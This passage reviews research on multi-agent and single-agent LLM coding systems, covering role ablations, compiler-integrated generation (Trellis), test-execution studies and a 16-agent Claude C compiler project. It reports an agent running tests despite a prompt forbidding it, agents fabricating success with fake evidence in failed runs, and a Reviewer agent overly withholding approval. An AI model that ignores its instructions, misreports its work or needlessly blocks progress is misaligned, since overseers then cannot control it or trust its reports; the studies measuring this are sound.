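*CodeTree* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) compares a system of four agents with baselines. The Thinker lists several strategies in words, the Solver turns a strategy into a program, and the Debugger revises a program that failed. The Critic scores each program and decides whether to refine it, drop it or accept it as the answer. Every method except the single-attempt baseline could write up to 20 programs per problem. The table shows how many of the 165 competition problems in the CodeContests set GPT-4o solved with each method.

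| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34 (21%) |
| Fresh attempts, filtered by the visible tests | 54 (33%) |
| CodeTree without the Critic (three versions) | 59 or 60 (36%) |
| Reflexion, in which one model comments on its own failures and tries again | 69 (42%) |
| Full CodeTree | 71 (43%) |

CodeTree solved 37 more problems than a single attempt, Reflexion, which does not use a team, solved 35 more, and resampling solved 20 more. Li and colleagues report CodeTree's gain over resampling as 22.4 percent, but that is its gain over a single attempt, and the gain over resampling is 10.3 percentage points. The limit of 20 also applied to programs rather than tokens, so it did not include the text that the Thinker and the Critic wrote.

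Averaged over five benchmarks, the versions with separate planning, coding and debugging agents but no Critic scored 75.8 to 76.5 percent, slightly below the 76.9 percent from resampling, which makes fresh attempts. The Critic added four to five points by choosing which programs to continue, bringing the full system to 80.6 percent, less than a point above Reflexion. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, resampling scored slightly higher than the full system, and the researchers suspect that small models have trouble following role instructions.

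### TraceCoder: a debugging team and its ablation

*TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides debugging among three agents. When a Python program fails its tests, an Instrumentation Agent inserts print statements that show what the program does as it runs. An Analysis Agent reads the printed trace and a record of earlier failed repairs, then writes a repair plan. A Repair Agent edits the original code. If a repair makes the code worse, the system can return to the version that passed the most tests. The agents have five repair attempts.

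In the researchers' example, a function should return only the positive numbers in a list, but it tests for `x >= 0` and so keeps zero. In the failed test, it returns `[0, 1]` instead of `[1]`. The trace adds a line showing that 0 passed the condition, which points to the faulty comparison. A current model would probably find this fault without a trace, but in a long program the extra lines can prevent a wrong guess.

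The ablation used the Complete version of BigCodeBench, a set of realistic Python tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 89.0% |
| Without the record of failed repairs | 86.8% |
| Without the return to the best version | 84.6% |
| Without the Instrumentation Agent | 78.5% |
| Without the Instrumentation and Analysis Agents | 75.1% |
| One attempt, no repair | 53.8% |

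The full TraceCoder system gained 35 points over a single attempt. The Repair Agent alone, working only from the failed tests, accounted for 21 of them. Adding the Analysis Agent brought about three more, and adding the Instrumentation Agent brought nearly eleven. Huang and colleagues also ran Self-Debugging, a loop in which one model revises its program from the execution results, and it solved 78.1 percent of the same tasks. TraceCoder did about as well as this single-model loop when it ran without the Instrumentation Agent's traces.

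The traces gave the team of agents information that the plain loop lacked. A single agent could have added the print statements itself, but the researchers did not test this, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separate roles. The ablation of Mut4All has the same problem, because removing its invention agent also removed the bug reports.

The token budgets were closer to equal on ClassEval, a set of 100 tasks that each ask for a whole Python class. TraceCoder solved 82 tasks with about 46,000 tokens per task, while Self-Debugging solved 61 with about 53,000. This is good evidence for TraceCoder's complete design, but not for its division into roles. Given 15 fresh attempts per task, which used roughly as many tokens as TraceCoder, the model alone solved 58 tasks at least once. This baseline received no feedback, while the repair systems apparently saw the results of the same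 tests that decided the score. On the easier HumanEval+ problems, TraceCoder and Self-Debugging tied when using two of the three models.

### One team with and without role instructions

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) isolated the role instructions more cleanly than any of the coding studies. Its team has three agents that run on the same model and speak in a fixed order. A Planner breaks the problem down, an Executor works out an answer and a Reviewer criticises it. The team has six of these cycles per problem.

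At the end of each cycle, the Reviewer either approves the answer or sends it back. Only an approved answer goes to the evaluator, another LLM that has the correct solution. The evaluator returns either a pass, which ends the run, or a fail with a hint, which all three agents see in the next cycle. If the team never submits anything, the evaluator grades its last answer once at the end.

For the comparison team, the researchers removed all instructions assigning roles. All three agents received the same short prompt, which told them to work on the problem together, give their current best answer and vote to submit or continue. The third agent's vote decided, as the Reviewer's approval did in the team with roles. The speaking order, the six cycles and the evaluator stayed the same.

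They ran both teams on 1,600 competition problems from Omni-MATH with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and on 400 of these with Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested Gemma and gpt-oss on 574 college science problems from SciBench.

**Specialisation.** On the competition problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12 percent of first cycles with role instructions, and in at least 85 percent without them. Most of the difference came from the Planner, whose role prompt forbids it from answering.

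**First answers.** Separate roles did not make the first submitted answer more accurate. On the competition problems, Gemma got 80.2 percent right with and without roles, and Llama's two results were within a point of each other. gpt-oss got 76.3 percent right without roles and 71.3 percent with them. Its answers vary a lot between attempts, so three independent solutions may have given it more chances to be right, but the experiments did not test this.

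The two teams differed most after a wrong first answer. With Gemma on the competition problems, the team without roles eventually solved 60.9 percent of the problems it first got wrong, and the team with roles solved 22.2 percent. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, 89 were eventually solved only by the team without roles and 4 only by the team with roles. Final accuracy was 92.1 percent without roles and 84.6 percent with them. The team without roles corrected its wrong first answers more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark.

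The submission records suggest why. The table covers the problems that each team first got wrong.

| Model and problems | Submissions per problem, with roles | Submissions per problem, without roles | Never submitted, with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, competition | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 (27%) |
| gpt-oss, competition | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 (11%) |
| Llama 3.3, competition | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 (74%) |
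| Gemma 4, science | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3 of 118 (3%) |
| gpt-oss, science | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1 of 124 (1%) |

The Reviewer kept withholding approval, so the team with roles learned less often that its answer was wrong. In the Gemma runs on competition problems, 53 percent of the refusals came before the first submission, when the team had no outside feedback. The role prompt tells the Reviewer not to approve in a cycle that follows a failure, but that rule covers only 19 percent of the refusals. In later cycles where it was free to approve, the Reviewer refused 75 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the third agent in the team without roles. Yang and colleagues think that an agent told to criticise will look for flaws.

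### Forcing the team to submit

To test this explanation, the researchers left the role prompts unchanged but submitted the team's answer after every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. They ran this version once, with Gemma on 400 of the competition problems.

| Team | Recovery after a wrong first answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, Reviewer decides | 18 of 91 (0.198) | 81.8% |
| Roles, submission every cycle | 57 of 93 (0.613) | 91.0% |
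| No roles | 45 of 82 (0.549) | 90.8% |

First-answer accuracy hardly changed, but recovery tripled once the Reviewer could no longer withhold answers. The paired comparison showed no difference between this team and the one without roles. So the roles themselves did little harm here, and most of the loss came from the Reviewer's ability to withhold answers.

In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether the team with roles made better or worse use of each verdict. They cut each run without roles short once it had received as many verdicts as the team with roles got on that problem. Recovery was then 0.9 percentage points higher with roles, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 3.3. This test is weak because a run with a single failing verdict cannot recover, which forced a tie in 141 of Gemma's 236 pairs on the competition problems. After a correction for a scoring fault, the difference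 was 2.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.4, so the team with roles may have used each verdict slightly better.

In a third version, the agents had no roles and also never saw the evaluator's verdicts or hints. With Gemma, this team recovered only 5.1 percent of the time, because it mostly repeated the same answer. The team with roles recovered 22.2 percent of the time, but the difference can't be credited to roles alone because the third version also lacked feedback. An experimenter running an ablation can remove both by accident, since the feedback reaches the agents through a slot in the role prompts.

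The setting also favoured frequent submission. The evaluator knew the correct answer when it wrote its hints, although a hint contained the answer word for word in at most 2.3 percent of failing verdicts. A pass always ended the run, so an extra submission could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A compiler is a much weaker check, so compiling more often may not make a team's code more correct. A strict reviewer could therefore be more useful in a coding team than in this experiment, as long as it doesn't stop the code from reaching the compiler.

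The comparison with feedback for both teams was also exploratory, because the researchers added it after fixing their main analysis plan. The forced-submission result comes from a single run of one model. Repeating the two Gemma runs without roles gave similar results, though the recovery gap on the science problems became only borderline statistically significant.

### One agent and several on equal budgets

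A single agent with the same budget is another useful baseline, because a team without roles still has three agents. Yang and colleagues had earlier run single agents on the same competition problems with the same cap on model calls. Gemma solved 86.9 percent alone and 84.6 percent in the team with roles, which used about twice as many calls. gpt-oss did about equally well alone and in that team. The later team without roles but with feedback solved 92.1 percent, more than the single Gemma agent, but the researchers did not compare those two directly.

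*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five designs of multi-agent team, allowing each the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use all its tokens in one call, while the teams divided theirs among their members. The tasks were questions that need several facts in sequence, with no code and no tools. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions for the single agent and two of the teams.

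| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Planner and workers in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, where the models produced hardly any useful reasoning. It also used fewer thinking tokens than the teams, which was possible because the budget was only an upper limit. Debate had almost caught up by 10,000 tokens, so the results suggest that there is no reason to prefer a team, rather than that the single agent clearly beats every team.

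Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason. Let C be everything a single agent can read, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that one agent writes for the next from C. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives:

```
I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)
```

I(Y; M) is the amount of information the messages carry about the answer. A summary can lose information from C but can't add any, so an ideal reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

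Real models are not ideal readers, and when the researchers replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, a planner with workers in sequence did better than the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead under milder corruption and when they added irrelevant sentences. In code, a message can carry new information if its author has run a program that the reader hasn't. The inequality is therefore not an argument against an agent that runs the compiler, but it is an argument against having that agent pass on only a summary of the errors.

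Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected results on 516 team configurations from nine published studies and sorted the comparisons by type of baseline.

| Baseline | Comparisons | Team's average difference |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by one agent | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several independent answers, combined by a method such as majority vote | 360 | −5.1 points |
| One agent with a matched limit on a resource such as thinking tokens | 114 | −1.2 points |
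| Published curves of accuracy against cost | 2 | +2.0 points |

Whether a team wins can depend on the baseline. In 318 cases, the studies compared the same team with both a single attempt and several combined answers. The team beat the single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it did not beat the combined answers. Most of those 53 wins over the single attempt were small enough to be noise.

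The nine studies are not a random sample. Six are sceptical audits, which helps explain why the teams lost on average even to a single attempt. Tran and Kiela supplied 96 of the 114 comparisons in the matched-limit row. The other 18 are the only ones on coding tasks, which come from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With equal limits on the number of iterations, the team scored 4.2 points lower on average and was ahead in only 5 of the 18. This is the most relevant result for programming, but it comes from one study.

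Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of when discussion between agents helps. In it, p is the share of agents with a correct answer, a is the chance that a wrong agent switches to the correct answer in one round of discussion, and b is the chance that a correct agent switches to a wrong one.

```
change in p = (1 − p)·a − p·b
```

Discussion raises accuracy only while p is below a / (a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the limit is two thirds, so discussion would lower the accuracy of a group in which 80 percent of the agents are right. If an outside checker blocks nine in ten of the harmful switches, b falls to 0.01 and the limit rises to about 95 percent. Such checks, especially good tests, are one reason that teams may do better in programming than in question answering.

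In his own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence for choosing among four candidates, and the evidence all five saw pointed to the wrong one. After three rounds of debate, the team chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time, worse than guessing. One agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time and used a small fraction of the tokens. Stronger models would probably share their evidence better, but the gap is large enough that it is a bad idea to hide a specification or an error message from the agent that has to act on it.

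### Where teams did better

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case for coding teams. It uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent receives a program it can run but whose source it can't read, along with the documentation. The agent has to write a replacement, and hidden tests compare its behaviour with the original's. The programs range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter.

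A lead agent could hand subtasks to workers that shared its workspace. Each worker saw only its own subtask and returned a final report. The models were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: Sol (the strongest), Terra, and Luna (the cheapest). Teams of Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much.

The researchers varied which stage of the work the lead delegated, and measured what each stage returned for the money:

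```
efficiency = (team score − solo score) / (team cost − solo cost)
```

Using Sol workers only for planning gained 3.8 points per extra 100 dollars. Using them for all three stages (planning, implementation and verification) gained 1.4, and no stage other than planning gained more than 2.4. A lead that delegated only planning, then wrote and tested the code itself, scored the same as a lead that delegated everything and cost half as much.

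Planning here meant running the target program in many ways to find out what it does. Several workers can do that at the same time, and each brings back facts the lead didn't have. Adding planners kept raising the score up to the largest team, which had 16 workers, but adding implementers or verifiers stopped helping beyond four. More implementers split the code into more files for the lead to combine.

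Which stage to delegate depends on the task. On Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries, implementation was the best stage to delegate. The benchmark had already supplied the plan by giving the agent the file layout and the tests.

Separate roles also let a team use different models for different jobs. With Luna planners and a Sol lead, the team got 47.5 percent of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9 percent of the extra cost. With Luna implementers, the score fell below that of a single Sol agent, and the cost went up. A Terra lead with Luna workers also did worse than a single Sol agent. These results suggest that a workflow with separate invention and implementation roles should save money on the agents that gather information, not on the agent that writes the code.

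The solo agent made about 20 tool calls per task, while the teams made between 44 and 140, and the researchers did not test a solo agent that kept probing until it had spent as much as a team. The results therefore show that spending more on delegation can improve the outcome, but a longer solo run might have achieved some of the same gain. Coordination also caused problems. A lead that had little guidance and could continue while its workers ran sometimes finished the task before their reports arrived. A tool that let running agents message each other didn't raise any team's score, and it lowered the scores of the Luna teams.

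*ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 100 data-analysis tasks from published Earth science studies. The tasks involve reading files, writing analysis code and reporting numbers. Five methods, each trained in two ways, designed the teams automatically, and all the agents ran on GPT-5. Nine of the ten resulting systems beat a single GPT-5 attempt. The best scored 32.0 out of 100, against 11.0 for the single attempt, and took about 4.5 times as long.

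The score multiplies the share of runs that produced usable numbers by the share of scientific targets that those numbers met. Most of the gain came from producing usable numbers more often. Among runs with usable output, the strongest teams and the single attempt met a similar share of the targets, typically 50 to 58 percent for the teams. The result resembles that of a repair loop that raises the compile rate more than the quality of the compiled code. Cheng and colleagues also trained the teams on similar queries and gave the baseline only one turn, so they did not test whether one agent with several turns would have done as well.

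The most economical team scored 29.4 and took 1.85 times as long as the single attempt. The extra time is worthwhile for someone who needs an analysis to finish, however much of the gain comes from the roles.

Separate roles can have different permissions. TraceCoder's Instrumentation Agent may add print statements but may not change the program's logic. Of 382 programs that had passed their tests, 381 still passed after the agent edited them. Huang and colleagues enforced this limit only through the prompt. Yang and colleagues used a stricter method, a fixed message format that gave the Planner no field for a final answer. The Planner never gave one, but between 8 and 17 percent of runs ended without a result because an agent kept breaking the format. Recovery improved, but final accuracy did not.

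### Who runs the compiler, and who sees its output

Every workflow in these studies must specify what triggers a check and which agents receive the result, a design decision that the role names tend to obscure.

| Workflow | What triggers a check | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMut | A fixed program, after every draft | The model that wrote the draft |
| Mut4All | A fixed program, after every draft | The refinement agent, without the specification |
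| TraceCoder | A fixed program, after every repair | All three agents, in different forms |
| Planner, Executor and Reviewer | The Reviewer's approval | All three agents, for one cycle |
| ProgramBench teams | Any agent, through the command line | The agent that ran it, while the lead gets the worker's report |

An approval step before compiling is hard to justify. In MetaMut, waiting for the model took far longer than compiling and running the code, so a reviewer deciding whether a draft is ready to compile could easily take longer than the compiler run it avoids. When a check takes hours, uses scarce hardware or has effects outside the test environment, an approval step can save money, but the workflow should record how often it blocks a draft, because the final score won't show this.

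A comparison between a team and a single agent also needs to match how often each can run the check, because two systems with the same number of tokens can receive very different numbers of error messages.

The full compiler output should go to the agent that edits the code, together with the specification. An earlier study from the same group as Yang and colleagues found that a dedicated reviewer identified real errors more precisely than an open discussion among agents did, but its correct criticism changed the next answer far less often. The criticism had more effect when it went directly into the working context of the agent solving the problem.

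A reviewer can still be useful after the tests have run. CodeTree's Critic examines programs that have already passed the visible tests and can send them back for more work. In one example, it rejected such a program, the Debugger revised it, and only the revised version passed the hidden tests. When Li and colleagues removed this verification step, GPT-4o mini's score on HumanEval fell from 94.5 to 91.5 percent, or about five problems. The effect is small, but the Critic adds a judgement that the tests couldn't make.

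None of these studies has tested the use of roles and the timing of compilation separately on code. Doing so would take four versions of one system, pairing either a single agent or a team with roles with a compiler that runs either after every draft or only on approval. All four would need the same number of tokens and would have to be scored on hidden tests, since a team that compiles more often will almost certainly have a higher compile rate.

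## Compiler errors in the work of full coding agents: records and costs

The workflows in the earlier sections mostly fix the order of work in advance. General coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, instead let one model decide when to plan, edit, compile and repair. A harness, the program around the model, gives it tools for reading and editing files and running shell commands. In each turn the model generates reasoning and one or more tool calls, and the harness executes the calls and adds their results to the context for the next turn.

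Compiling is optional for a general agent, which can edit several files without running a compiler, or read an error message and carry on with something else. In MetaMut, a fixed program ran the compiler, so every draft was compiled.

### Errors that agents leave behind

In *Trellis*, Du, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in OpenCode on C, C++ and TypeScript tasks from real repositories. The models were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion parameters) and Super (120 billion), and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Of the attempts that produced a final patch, 24 to 37 percent introduced at least one compiler error, depending on the model. Of the attempts that introduced an error, 30 to 74 percent still had one in the final patch.

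Of the attempts that ended with compiler errors, 17 to 38 percent had at least one unchecked error, meaning that the agent never compiled the affected file after breaking it. In the rest, the agent compiled every broken file at some point after the error appeared but still finished with broken code. It may have ignored the message, failed to find a repair or compiled with different settings from the researchers'. Compiling automatically after every edit would catch the unchecked errors, but it's less clear how much it would help with the others.

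Agents without a compiler also leave errors in their code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) examines how agents repair rule violations in proposed code changes. The researchers built the final code of 851 runs that had counted as successful repairs, and 14 percent of the Rust repairs did not compile. These failures occurred where agents had no compiler, and they included calls to functions that don't exist and breaches of Rust's thread-safety rules.

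### Repair windows

Du and colleagues define a repair window as the sequence of actions that begins with an edit introducing a compiler error and ends when the file compiles again. In one example, Nemotron Super broke `ffi.c`, then repeatedly read it, reasoned about it and edited it. The file compiled again after about 300 seconds and 8,500 generated tokens.

| Model | Repair windows | Mean output tokens | Share of tokens | Mean time | Share of time |
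|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 87 | 11,500 | 26.5% | 160 s | 26.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 166 | 5,200 | 15.3% | 207 s | 16.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98 | 1,900 | 14.6% | 93 s | 16.7% |

The shares cover only attempts that contained a repair window. If those attempts were no longer than the others, repair windows used at most about a tenth of all output tokens. This count is conservative because Du and colleagues included only errors that the agent detected and fixed, started counting at detection, and left out turns that didn't touch the broken file. It therefore omits failed repairs, which may well use the most tokens.

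Most of the repairs were small, and more than half changed between one and five lines. To test whether repairs had to reach beyond the original edit, the researchers kept only the changes that fell inside the text of that edit and compiled the result. For 40 to 60 percent of the repairs, the file still compiled. In these cases the fix lay within code that the model had just written, yet the agent used further turns and thousands of tokens to reach it. The true share could be higher, because errors that agents repaired elsewhere may also have had a local fix. However, the test checks only whether the file compiles, and the discarded changes may have mattered for its behaviour.

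### Compiling and repairing before the edit is finished

If the fix usually lies in the code that the model is writing, the cheapest time to make it is before the edit ends. Trellis, the system that Du and colleagues built, sits between the harness and the model and works as follows:

1. The model starts a tool call that edits a file. Trellis reads the file name and the text to be replaced, and gives the compiler the unchanged code before that point.
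2. Trellis passes the new code to the compiler as the model generates it, so checking and generation overlap.
3. At the end of statements and declarations, the compiler reports a place from which generation could restart. At some of these places it also saves a copy of its own state.
4. When the compiler finds an error that no further code could remove, it reports the error and the latest position from which a different continuation could still avoid it.
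5. Trellis goes back to a restart point at or before that position, and the model generates the code again from there. Trellis inserts a comment warning about the error and blocks the last token of the failed version, which stops the model from repeating it exactly.
6. When the edit is complete, the compiler reads the rest of the file and gives a final verdict.

In an example based on one of Super's runs, the model adds an erase function to a C++ header and writes the type name `iterator` twice in a loop. The compiler reports the error while the model is still generating. Generation restarts inside the loop, and the compiler resumes from the state it saved after the function's declaration, so it doesn't have to reread the whole file.

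Trellis decides when to stop retrying by using the same kind of comparison as in the choice between repair and fresh drafts. A retry that uses c tokens and succeeds with probability p is worthwhile while c/p is below H, the number of tokens the agent would need to fix the error itself in later turns. With made-up values of 150 tokens per retry, a 25 percent chance of success and an H of 1,900, c/p is 600, so Trellis would retry. If a few failures lower the estimated chance to 5 percent, c/p rises to 3,000 and Trellis returns control to the agent, along with the compiler's errors. The full rule also plans two steps ahead and estimates c, p and H from earlier runs.

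An agent may also break code for good reason, for example by calling a function it's about to declare in another file. Trellis therefore allows errors that existed before the edit, and errors outside the edited text that involve names used in that text.

Du and colleagues modified about 3,500 lines in each of two production compilers, Clang and the TypeScript compiler tsc, so that they could read unfinished code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' system instead filled the gaps in unfinished Rust code with placeholders. In tests on real repositories, neither modified compiler accepted a file with a planted error, and the modified tsc rejected 2 of 2,565 valid files.

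The main evaluation used 318 tasks, with five runs of each. In each table cell, the first figure is for ordinary OpenCode and the second is for OpenCode with Trellis.

| Model | Changed files that compile | Full project builds | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 84.4% → 94.9% | 66.2% → 73.5% | 61.2% → 68.0% | 11.2% → 12.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 88.4% → 93.9% | 71.6% → 75.1% | 65.8% → 68.9% | 21.6% → 21.6% |
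| Gemma 4 31B | 96.3% → 98.9% | 77.8% → 79.5% | 73.4% → 75.4% | 31.3% → 32.6% |

The gains in the first three columns are statistically significant, but the gains in tasks solved are not. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and most failures had causes that a compiler can't detect. Token use rose by about 6 percent for Nano and less than 2 percent for the other two. In comparisons at equal token budgets, Nano and Super still did better with Trellis at nearly every budget, so the extra tokens don't explain the gain.

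A second experiment separated the effect of the restarts from that of the error messages. The researchers returned to points in Nano's runs where Trellis had begun to retry and continued each one five times with restarts and five times with only the compiler's errors. With restarts, the share of files that compiled rose from 73.9 to 81.8 percent and the share of tests passed rose from 49.4 to 52.3 percent. However, the share of tasks solved fell from 12.5 to 11.7 percent, and the average time rose from 151 to 199 seconds. The experiment did not include the ordinary agent, so it's unclear how much of the overall gain came from sending errors back after every edit, which is much easier to build.

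Gemma made the fewest errors and gained the least. Du and colleagues expect that stronger models would make fewer errors in these languages but that each error would cost more to repair, though they didn't test any stronger models. Trellis would probably be more useful to a frontier model in a language where the model's code still often fails to compile.

### When running the code is worth the cost

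Agents can also check code by running tests, but this takes longer than compiling, needs a working installation of the project and can fill the context with output. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted test runs in 7,745 public records of agents fixing Python bugs. The average was 8.8 per task, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one harness to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 in another.

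They then varied access to execution while keeping each agent's harness and model the same. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and OpenCode with the older, smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 32B each attempted 200 bugs under five conditions. In the strictest, the prompt prohibited running tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. In the loosest, the agent could run anything. Two others set budgets of one and three runs, and the last only included a reminder that runs cost money. The table shows three of the five conditions, with 100 bugs per row.

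| Agent | Bugs from | Solved, no runs | Solved, budget of one run | Solved, unrestricted | Tokens, no runs | Tokens, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 61 | 64 | 69,000 | 158,000 |
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 64 | 67 | 63,000 | 167,000 |
| Codex | SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 68 | 73 | 409,000 | 473,000 |
| Codex | SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 72 | 75 | 539,000 | 544,000 |
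| OpenCode | SWE-bench Lite | 7 | 14 | 6 | 196,000 | 266,000 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 17 | 14 | 109,000 | 337,000 |

The two commercial agents solved 279 of 400 bugs in total with unrestricted execution and 274 with no execution, a gap of 1.25 percentage points. Removing execution cut Claude Code's token use by 56 to 62 percent and its time by 48 to 54 percent. The savings for Codex were much smaller.

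Claude Code didn't fully obey the instruction and tried to run tests in 16 to 18 percent of the tasks. It got an average of about 0.4 usable results per task, compared with about five when execution was unrestricted. When Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified half with the test commands blocked, it solved 63 bugs, compared with 67 with unrestricted execution. No difference was statistically significant, but the statistical tests ruled out a gap of more than five points in only one of the six comparisons, so execution may still have a real benefit of a few points.

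The agents rarely needed to run tests to find the fault. On bugs that they solved both with and without execution, the two commercial agents edited a correct file at least 95 percent of the time in either condition. Tests also often passed when the agents had not fixed the bug. Among bugs that Claude Code failed to solve both with and without execution, and for which it ran tests after editing, the tests it chose passed at least once in 81 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for Codex.

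Execution changed the outcome in only 53 of the 600 pairs of runs, improving it in 29 and worsening it in 24. Lin and colleagues conclude that an agent should run code selectively, but they have no rule for identifying the 29 in advance. Complexity didn't predict them. On bugs whose official fix had four or more separate edits, Claude Code solved more without execution, though there were only 13 such bugs. The small Qwen model did best when limited to one execution, apparently because repeated test output took up too much of its context. With unlimited executions, it more often failed to produce any patch.

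These are well-known bugs in popular Python projects, so the commercial models may have seen some of the fixes in training. Qwen may have seen them too. Lin and colleagues point out that its training ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's bugs come from an older collection and their fixes were public long before. The results are also weak evidence about compilers, because Python has no separate compile step that an agent must pass, and a compiler's report is usually quicker and shorter than a test log. The Rust repairs in *Fixed or Deleted?* suggest that going without a check is riskier in a language where a small mistake stops the whole program from building.

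### Why logs are poor evidence of cause

Lin and colleagues could estimate the effect of execution because they varied it deliberately, whereas most studies of agents only analyze logs. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, 71 percent of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Repairs that lasted much longer than a typical successful recovery rarely worked, and the researchers recommend that agents limit the effort they spend on a repair and reconsider the diagnosis. This advice is sensible, but long repairs may not themselves cause failure, because the hardest faults produce both, as in the probability model.

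The harness may also affect the length of a run. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, cites an earlier finding that failed runs were 12 to 82 percent longer than successful ones. A successful run might be short because the harness stops early, has a good search method, or sets a low limit on the number of turns. One of the log studies compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one harness with DeepSeek-V3 in another, so it couldn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

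*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) recommends building often after small edits, because the build errors that its agent failed to repair followed much larger code changes (a median of 714.5 changed lines) than those it repaired (75). Large changes might cause harder errors, but developers might also make large changes when the task is harder anyway. An experiment could settle this by having the same agent do a task twice, building after every edit in one run and only at the end in the other.

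An agent's own account of its checks is even less reliable. *Failure as a Process* found fabricated success, where the agent reports a result with fake evidence, in 26 percent of failed runs. A harness should therefore run the compiler itself to check whether the code compiles.

### Sixteen agents writing a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust with little supervision. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they used 2 billion input tokens and generated 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had about 100,000 lines of code.

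Carlini supplied the goal and a few design decisions. The compiler had to be compatible with GCC, depend only on Rust's standard library, support several processor types and be able to compile the Linux kernel. He assigned no agent to coordinate the others. Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code, and a loop started a new session whenever one ended. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. After working on the task, an agent merged its changes and deleted its claim.

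Most agents picked whichever problem seemed the most obvious to work on next. Carlini gave a few others standing roles, such as removing duplicated code, making the compiler faster, improving the code it produced, criticising the design and maintaining the documentation.

Carlini put most of his effort into the checks. The Rust compiler can reject a badly typed program, but it can't check whether a C compiler written in Rust translates C correctly. The agents therefore relied on compiler test suites and on attempts to build open-source programs. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added an automatic test stage that new changes had to pass. Because long logs take up context, he had the test program print only a few lines, with the word ERROR and its reason on the same line so that a text search would find them. The program could also run a fixed 1 or 10 percent sample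 of the tests.

The agents worked well in parallel while there were many independent failing tests. But when they began compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler were not the source of the fault. If it failed, compiling some of those files with GCC narrowed the search. This let each agent work on a different bug, which mattered more than the number of agents.

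The finished compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three processor types, along with programs such as SQLite and PostgreSQL, and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. Carlini lists its faults too:

- It calls GCC for the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors.
- Its assembler and linker were still unreliable, and the demonstration used GCC's.
- It can't build every project.
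- Its optimised output is less efficient than GCC's output with optimisation turned off.
- New features and bug fixes kept breaking existing functions, even late in the project.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the review, Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that AI automates implementation and makes design more important. His conclusion fits the division of work in this project, where a person chose the goals, the main design and the tests.

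The experiment is a single case in which the arrangement worked. Carlini didn't compare it with a single agent on the same budget, or with the same team without the special roles. He had tried the project with earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.5, which could pass large test suites but not compile any large real project. The model therefore clearly mattered, though his harness may also have improved between attempts. Claude had no internet access during the work, but it had probably seen a lot of compiler source code in the public code it was trained on.

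### Build repair in companies

Companies run simpler repair loops on far more code. Fu, Eldh and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-repair without test cases*, tested one on embedded software at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. When a build failed in the continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests new code, a parallel job asked a model for a patch and reran the build. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 of more than 40,000 errors and tried four 7-billion-parameter models, which were small enough to run inside the company.

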